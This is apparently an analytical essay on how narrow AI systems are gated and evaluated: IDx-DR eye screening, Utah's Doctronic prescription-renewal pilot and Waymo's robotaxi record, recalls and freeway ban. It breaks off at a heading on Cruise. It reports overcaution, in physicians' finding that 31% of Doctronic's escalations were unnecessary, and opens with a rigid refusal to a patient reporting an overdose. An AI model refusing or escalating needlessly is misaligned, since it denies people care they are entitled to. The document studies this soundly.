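Scoring every reply as an acceptance or a refusal can reward a dangerous response. Suppose a patient tells a prescription assistant that she has just swallowed the whole bottle. Overdoses are not on its list of tasks, so "I can only help with renewals" would count as a correct refusal, but she needs the assistant to bring in a person immediately. Laboratory tests can measure how consistently the assistant follows its list, but the list may be wrong, and the people who wrote it may not find out until they see what real patients write and what happens to them afterwards.

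## Clinical trials and supervised pilots in medicine

Some of the best evidence about confined medical systems comes from IDx-DR, a program that only examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the program decides, without a physician looking at the images first, whether the patient should see an eye specialist. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty to win FDA authorisation, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

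### The IDx-DR trial

The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. None had a history of the eye disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) compares the program's answers with grades from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which were treated as correct. The centre worked from wide stereoscopic photographs and scans of the retina's layers, which certified photographers took of the same patients with better equipment.

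The researchers decided in advance that the program had to exceed 85% sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease whom it detects) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without more than mild disease whom it clears). It scored 87.2% and 90.7%. These targets were a stage gate in the strict sense, though the program passed the sensitivity target narrowly. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

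About 24% of the participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the program would correctly refer about 208 and miss 30. It would also refer 71 who didn't need a referral, so about three in four referrals would be correct. The program could grade the photographs of 96.1% of participants, and a clinic would have to send the rest elsewhere.

This trial was possible because the program answers one narrow question, and a better examination can show within days whether the answer is right. The authorisation covers much the same people as the trial. But the trial measured whether the program was right, not whether patients kept their sight.

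### Effects on care and results from routine use

In a later randomised trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Much of this difference comes from convenience, since the AI group was already at the clinic. Of the 25 participants with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see a specialist. The program is authorised only for people aged 22 or over, so the trial is also an example of testing a program outside its authorised domain before relying on it there.

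In Bangladesh, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the days on which a specialist eye clinic used the AI. On those days the specialists saw about 40% more patients per hour. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the random choice of days makes it unlikely that the result came from the clinic using the AI on easier days. Neither trial followed patients long enough to count cases of blindness.

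Results from routine care depend heavily on the criteria used to define disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of IDx-DR on images from a Dutch diabetes care system. Three retinal specialists graded the images by two sets of criteria. The program's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other. Its sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was only 62% to 64%, although some of the patients it missed may still have received a referral for a milder grade.

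Even by the stricter comparison, 97% of the program's all-clears were correct, but a program can reach that figure while missing a third of cases, because most people screened are healthy. If 80 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a program with 68% sensitivity misses 26 of them. It also correctly clears about 790 healthy people, so the 26 mistakes make up only 3% of all-clears.

The review also covers a Spanish program, NaIA-RD, which researchers studied in more than 42,000 patients before and after general practitioners began using it. The practitioners detected more disease with the program and kept specificity high. The study was much larger than the American trial, but it had no randomised comparison, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the improvement.

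Clinics have also used IDx-DR on other kinds of patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes its use on inpatients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany. The centre needed its own data because people ill enough for a hospital stay differ from those in the 2018 trial. The manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics now have the program, which suggests demand for it but doesn't show how accurate it is.

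### Utah's gate of 250 prescriptions

Utah's prescription pilots began with much less evidence. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore did not have to pass a trial like IDx-DR's. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study that its founders helped to write. Across 500 urgent-care visits, the program's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-standing blood-pressure prescription, so the study provides little evidence about renewals.

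Under the agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, then review every case for the next 1,000. After that, they check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

That last phase would catch rare faults slowly. Suppose the program handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a particular mistake in five of them. Physicians who check a random 5% have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and those who check 10% have a 41% chance. Under the agreement, a language model also reviews every interaction, but a second model may miss the kinds of mistakes the first one makes.

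The state has since changed how it counts the 250 prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 of its own. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described a count for each class in January 2026, when the signed agreement still gave a single total. That description may have been an early report of the change or a mistake.

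The change is an improvement because, under the old count, nearly all of the 250 prescriptions could have been for blood pressure and cholesterol, and blood thinners would have moved to the next stage with them. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before every group has moved to the next stage.

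After 250 faultless cases, the rule of three now bounds the failure rate at 1.2% for each group of medicines, but not for each medicine within it. The group for preventing blood clots includes both aspirin and apixaban. If only 40 of its 250 prescriptions were for apixaban, that drug's failure rate could be as high as about 7% even if all 40 were faultless.

The Office must also approve each move to phase two, so reaching 250 is not enough by itself. Under its general guidance, a pilot ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate and cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. Doctronic's agreement sets no such rate, so the Office has to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them.

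The state has dropped two drugs from the list: flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache tablet. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed stricter rules for several medicines that stayed. Before each renewal, a patient on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. The program would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids.

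These proposals usefully narrow the domain. A list of permitted drugs covers all patients on apixaban alike, but the danger is concentrated in those who are bleeding, have failing kidneys or are about to have surgery.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the remaining 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overcautious.

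Applied to 100 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| Program's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Escalate | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |

Without the review, six or seven of every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though the physician wanted to hold them back. At that rate, one request from each of the 1,000 patients in phase two would lead to about 65 such renewals. A physician would still see them, but only after they had gone to the pharmacy, when some patients would already have the tablets.

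This doesn't mean that 65 patients would come to harm. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed that more was needed. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement on a published scale, and the early cases ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. About three months into the pilot, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

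The 97% figure is generous, however, because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the program's score. If two physicians working independently would each approve 91% of the recommendations, counting a case as correct when either approves would give a score of 99%, while requiring both to approve would give 83%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on information the program had collected. If its questions missed a recent fall, a reviewer reading its notes might miss the fall too and approve the renewal, as the program had. The reviewers also knew the program's recommendation, which may have influenced them. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation.

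Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Even with 100 recommended renewals, 91 agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

### Agreement as a pass mark

A high agreement rate can come from easy cases. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for comparing raters, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

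A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table above, the program and the physicians agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests (65.5 + 19.3). The program favoured renewal in 72% of cases and the physicians in about 74%. Two raters deciding at random in those proportions would agree 61% of the time, so kappa is about 0.61. The Spanish eye program's kappa with ophthalmologists was 0.82 on patients who needed referral.

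The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and the calculation treats a request for more information as a decision not to renew. It does show that the program didn't simply recommend renewal every time. If it had, physicians would have agreed with only about 74% of its decisions.

A fairer standard for the program might be how often physicians agree with each other. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reviewers agreed with the program about as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, a pass mark of 99% would be unreasonable, since a second physician couldn't meet it either. The Office's practice of rating the risk of each disagreement is more informative than agreement rates, because the rates could be identical even if physicians disagreed only about harmless details and the program occasionally made a dangerous mistake.

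Companies can also change an agreement rate by escalating more or fewer cases. A program that sends every difficult case to a person will have a high agreement rate on the easy ones that remain. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the program to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations physicians considered unnecessary. This would add at most about nine renewals per 100 requests. Because all nine would come from the doubtful cases that the program now escalates, the change might also lead it to approve some of the other 19 by mistake. The Office says that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it, which seems sensible while the sample is small.

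Nolla's acne pilot has stricter requirements. It sets a pass mark of 95% agreement with no missed hard stops, and two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve every prescription in the first stage. The hard stops block patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The second stage requires weekly reviews of past prescriptions, and the third requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of them. A severe adverse event returns every case to physician review.

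Doctronic's 97% would pass this test but its 91% would not, and both fall short of the threshold of over 98% in Legion's psychiatric pilot. Because the first stage of Nolla's test has only 100 patients, a program below the 95% standard could pass by chance. If physicians disagreed with a program 9% of the time, it would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 95%.

The state's reason for being stricter with Nolla is that starting a treatment involves more responsibility than continuing one. The Office also says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, Doctronic seems to warrant stricter gates than Nolla, at least for some medicines. A patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin, but a bleed in the brain from a blood thinner may be permanent. Doctronic's agreement allowed blood thinners from the start, with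 no numeric pass mark.

### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They considered a prescription renewal a medical decision, because someone must check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. In a passage quoted by News From The States, they warned that patients who keep renewing without such a check may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

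The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It adds that the program questions each patient before a renewal. It also tells the board that letters of this kind may come only from public meetings.

This was a reasonable answer about phase one, but it did not address the board's main objection, which was to what the program would do once that review ended. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) made the same criticism in May, warning that physician review would become episodic instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, urged the board in June to press for stronger safeguards.

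The board was also right that the program may lack important information. It has access to the patient's answers and a list of the prescriptions they have filled, but not necessarily to their medical record. The Office's May memo lists what the program could miss, such as worsening kidney tests, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The patient's usual physician may not know about the renewal either, because Doctronic does not send them an alert (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The company does update the prescription network, where the physician's software can find the renewal.

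The Office considered requiring the medical record or a free video visit before renewal. Instead, it required Doctronic only to recommend these and record why patients declined. It argued that ordinary care often doesn't meet the stricter rule, since telehealth companies and pharmacists already renew some medicines without a full record. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and the stricter rule might exclude many of the people who most need help with renewals.

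That is a serious argument, but part of the memo undermines it. The Office says that missing records matter less because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later, the Office proposes laboratory tests for patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which are on the list.

The state did not order the suspension the board wanted, but it set up a working group with the board, removed flecainide and now has outside evaluators examine new proposals.

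### Scope creep and liability

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, belongs to the group that advises Utah on AI in health care. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but raises two further problems. The first is scope creep, especially when a vendor substantially changes its system after an institution has accepted it.

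Under Doctronic's agreement, the program could complete its 250 prescriptions in one version and enter phase two in another. The company plans to use clinical outcomes to train the program further and to update its safety settings regularly, but the agreement doesn't require an updated program to return to phase one. The FDA's planned-change procedure for medical devices addresses this problem by requiring a test for each update.

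So far the state has mostly tightened Doctronic's limits, but the wider experiment has grown quickly. Utah now also has a renewal pilot from August AI and a physical therapy pilot from Expect Fitness, and its slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined. Each pilot needs its own agreement and each agreement gets a review, so this growth is not necessarily scope creep. It could become scope creep if reviewers examined the next company's diagnoses less closely because of Doctronic's record with renewals.

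Mello's other concern is that the contract is unclear about what Doctronic owes a patient injured by a mistaken renewal. The company's terms of service made this worse, because they said it could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would have been $200 for all but a few patients. The Office proposed striking the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or buy malpractice insurance.

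A physician's name appears on every prescription, and the Office says that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. Under the signed agreement, however, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain conduct rules against physicians merely for being the named prescriber, if they relied on the program and had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the physician's licence is a weaker safeguard than the name on the prescription suggests. IDx-DR has a simpler arrangement, in which the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this exceptional.

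### Phase two and the missing comparison

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In its public account in late October 2026, the Office did not say whether any group of medicines had reached phase two or what followed the agreement's expiry that month, although it noted that a continuation would need its decision. The signed agreement allows a single extension of up to 12 months, but the Office's guidance permits two. The Office must also report on its pilots to the state legislature each year before November 30.

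Progress may be slow because the Office has judged the results not good enough and held medicines back, which would mean the gate is working. It may also be slow because too few patients have used the program to reach 250 prescriptions in any group, in which case the delay is not evidence about safety. The public cannot tell these explanations apart without the number of prescriptions in each group.

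Even a perfect record in phase two would not show that patients are better off. The pilot's main promise is that people will run out of medicine less often. The Office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take medicines as prescribed, but nobody knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. Some patients stop because of cost or side effects, and others forget. About three months into the pilot, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

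Those measurements will need a comparison group. Someone who finds the website, photographs a pill bottle and answers a page of questions is probably more determined than average to keep taking the medicine. Suppose 85% of Doctronic's users still have their tablets six months later, compared with 75% of other patients. The program might have caused the difference, or it might have attracted people who would have had them anyway. The Office acknowledges in its memo that it doesn't know how users differ from other patients.

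A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. The state could invite eligible patients to take part, give a random half immediate access to the program, and help the rest renew through a clinic as usual. Researchers would count days without medicine, emergency visits and serious side effects in both groups. Gaps in treatment are common enough that a trial of a few hundred patients might detect a large improvement. Serious bleeding is much rarer, so a trial of that size could easily miss an increase.

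## Road records of driverless taxis

Measuring a rare harm takes a very large number of cases, and driverless taxis come closer to that number than any medical pilot. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company expanded its service in stages, and federal rules require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can follow much of what happened after each expansion.

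### How Waymo widened its service

Google's engineers began testing the cars in 2009 with safety drivers at the wheel. In 2017 the company let selected residents of the Phoenix suburbs ride, still mostly with a safety driver, and in October 2020 it opened fully driverless rides to the public there. In San Francisco it also began with safety drivers, then offered driverless rides to employees in 2022, later to selected members of the public, and in June 2024 to anyone with the app. It added freeways later, first for employees riding without a driver in Phoenix in January 2024, then for the public in November 2025.

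Waymo still goes through early stages of deployment when it enters a new city. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel for its German service. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo carried only a limited number of riders there at first.

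The steps have become much shorter, however. Waymo took more than three years in Phoenix to go from its first public passengers to open driverless service. In Denver, it took about a year to go from the first test drives to a gradual public opening in September 2026. It also opened in San Diego and Tampa that month. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put Waymo's total at 14 cities. Waymo now has 15 markets, and its paid rides have grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In eight cities, passengers aged 13 to 17 can ride without an adult.

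Shorter stages make sense if most of what Waymo learned in Phoenix also holds in Denver. Pedestrians and lane markings are much the same in both cities, but snow is a new problem.

### California's permits

Two agencies control the staged rollout of driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads. It issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which means offering the service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Its pilot permits allow free rides, with or without a safety driver, and its deployment permits allow fares.

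A permit can also set the domain. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides, but only in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. Waymo still needed approval to open in San Diego, which it received in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

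These permits were less strict than they look. Companies had to test their cars and certify that they were ready, but neither agency set a crash rate they had to beat before moving to the next stage. Officials had to decide what counted as good enough after seeing the results, as with Doctronic in Utah. The DMV's power to suspend or amend a permit later mattered more. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017 without such a sequence of permits, though Texas Public Radio reports that new rules require companies to register with the state and make emergency plans with local law enforcement.

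### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison between its crash rate and that of human drivers. It works roughly as follows.

1. Waymo counts its rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver.
2. It takes its crashes from the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.
3. It calculates a human crash rate from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas. The calculation includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and it leaves out freeways.
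4. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police.
5. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

The results to June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo does not show separate results for cities where its cars have driven too little for a statistical comparison.

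| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Chance could easily have made the count one or seven. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so the benefit is large even at the lower end.

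Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The gap is much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 169 and 88, and these make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the rear-end crashes a person may have driven into a robotaxi that had braked or stopped.

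An earlier version of this comparison was peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmarks (confidence interval 39% to 99%). There were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. The newer figures also show lower crash rates, over almost five times the mileage, but have not gone through the same review.

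### Who did the comparing

Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, and the company also supplies the mileage data. Outsiders can check part of the result, because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and Waymo lists which ones it counted. The human benchmark is harder to check, since it depends on several debatable choices.

Waymo's comparison adjusts the human crash rate for unreported injuries. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, which raises the human rate by nearly half, from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without the adjustment, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report even minor contact, but the 32% is a national estimate that may not fit San Francisco or Austin. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so the 95% figure does not depend on it.

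The comparison with human drivers also depends on the city. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, mainly because the benchmarks differ.

Critics of these benchmarks also object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, drivers looking at their phones and people in old cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) partly answers this with data from the insurer Swiss Re on 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars with modern safety features.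 Insurance claims also take fault into account, which crash counts do not. But some of the study's authors worked for Waymo, so it is only partly independent, and it doesn't isolate sober, attentive drivers.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) had no such tie. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, they compared accidents involving automated cars with those involving human drivers in similar conditions. The automated cars had lower odds of an accident in most situations, but about twice the odds when turning and five times the odds at dawn or dusk. The study pooled cars from several companies and lacked data on how many miles each system had driven at dusk, so it can't show that Waymo has this weakness. Its findings are still a reason to want separate results for each condition as well as each city.

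Tesla's public safety claim is much weaker evidence. The company launched driverless taxis in Austin in mid-2025, and its registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 cars in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November. Tesla says its taxis have caused zero injuries, according to Texas Public Radio. Without the mileage, nobody can work out which injury rates a count of zero rules out. The claim also covers only injuries the taxis "caused", which leaves Tesla to judge fault, whereas Waymo's comparison counts every injury crash its cars are in.

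### How many miles would show that robotaxis kill less often

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose driverless cars have driven n miles without a death. The reasoning behind the rule of three then applies to each mile:

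(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million miles seemed far out of reach, since a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and with half a million rides a week it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

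The calculation assumes no deaths, but people have died in at least two crashes involving driverless Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist died after he hit the back of a Waymo and another driver struck him. Waymo's driving does not appear to have caused either death. However, the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so excluding these two would favour Waymo. Counting both in full would be unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once even if several vehicles were in the crash. If both were counted in full, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to support the same conclusion.

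The comparison has other weaknesses. The national rate covers rural highways and freeways as well as city streets. Waymo has changed its software many times, so any one version has driven only a fraction of the total miles. The calculation also shows only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times what Waymo had driven. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, and it takes about 96 deaths to reach 20%. Injuries and airbag deployments are more useful measures for now because they happen often enough to estimate their rates.

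### School buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

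The cars were still operating in the same domain, on the same streets, but millions of earlier miles did not show how the new version would behave around a school bus. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, by which time it had received 12 citations related to the fault. None of the cars had hit anyone. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed the update was enough.

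The cars kept passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary, shows why a software fix alone could not solve the problem. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly stopped the car and referred the case to the worker, who made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

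In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether a remedy had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and an offence can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

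A crash rate would show almost none of this, nor most of the incidents in a CNN analysis from June 2026, which found hundreds of cases in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Neither side can show whether the cars are worse than human drivers without a count of how often people do the same things, but often passing stopped school buses is dangerous even if no child has been in the way yet.

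### Floods and a power cut

Floods exposed a weakness in how the cars handled the edge of their domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, the company narrowed the operational design domain by adding weather restrictions and updating its maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had these changes by April 20, 2026. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, which weather restrictions can prevent only if the company knows where the flooding is.

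Stopping can fail as a safety measure too. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each dark signal as a four-way stop, but many stopped and sent requests for help to remote staff, who couldn't keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Workers had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

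Stopping is a reasonable safe response for one car, because other traffic can go round it, but a poor one when hundreds of cars stop at once. That is likely to happen because the cars share the same software and the same pool of remote staff. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem, nor would an average over millions of ordinary miles.

### Freeways

Expanding onto freeways was the largest step that Waymo reversed. Public rides on California freeways began in November 2025. Within a year, the company had tried three times to stop its cars from driving into closed lanes, but the cars entered closed lanes again after each attempt.

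| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information on planned closures |
| May 18 | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software from June 16 and began to return on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6 |
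| November 9 | Three | Stopped all freeway rides on November 11, as California banned them |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs that closed the ramps. In the Bay Area, they passed between the cones that marked off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these errors to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of one. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the cars when it detected that they might be in one.

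The faults with school buses and construction zones both occurred because a sensible rule overrode a more important one. It is usually right to get out of a bus's way or to steer round a hazard. A car has far more rules that can conflict than the Andersons' medicine robot does, and changing one part of the software can alter which rule takes priority in a situation nobody was thinking about.

The return to freeways lasted a little over four months. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that on November 5 three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and that the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 6, Waymo changed the cars' approved operating scope to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes,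 according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

On November 11 the DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit to ban driverless freeway trips. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working. Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere that day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. On November 19 it filed two recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One deals with closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy at the end of November. The other follows a collision in May and deals with police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall by November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo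 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so none of the 24 entries in the table would have raised a crash rate for its freeway driving. The figure of 95% fewer serious crashes also could not have revealed a problem on freeways, because its human benchmark covers only surface streets.

Mistakes at freeway lane closures should be counted per closure encountered, not per mile, because a car can drive thousands of freeway miles without meeting a closed lane. Waymo has published how many closures its cars entered but not how many they encountered. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 100, the company would need about 300 encounters without a mistake. At a rate of one in 100, a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a week would still drive among road workers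 ten times a week.

The encounters would also have to be independent, but the failures so far were not. Eighteen of the 24 entries happened on four days, when several cars met similar closures and failed in the same way.

### Cruise

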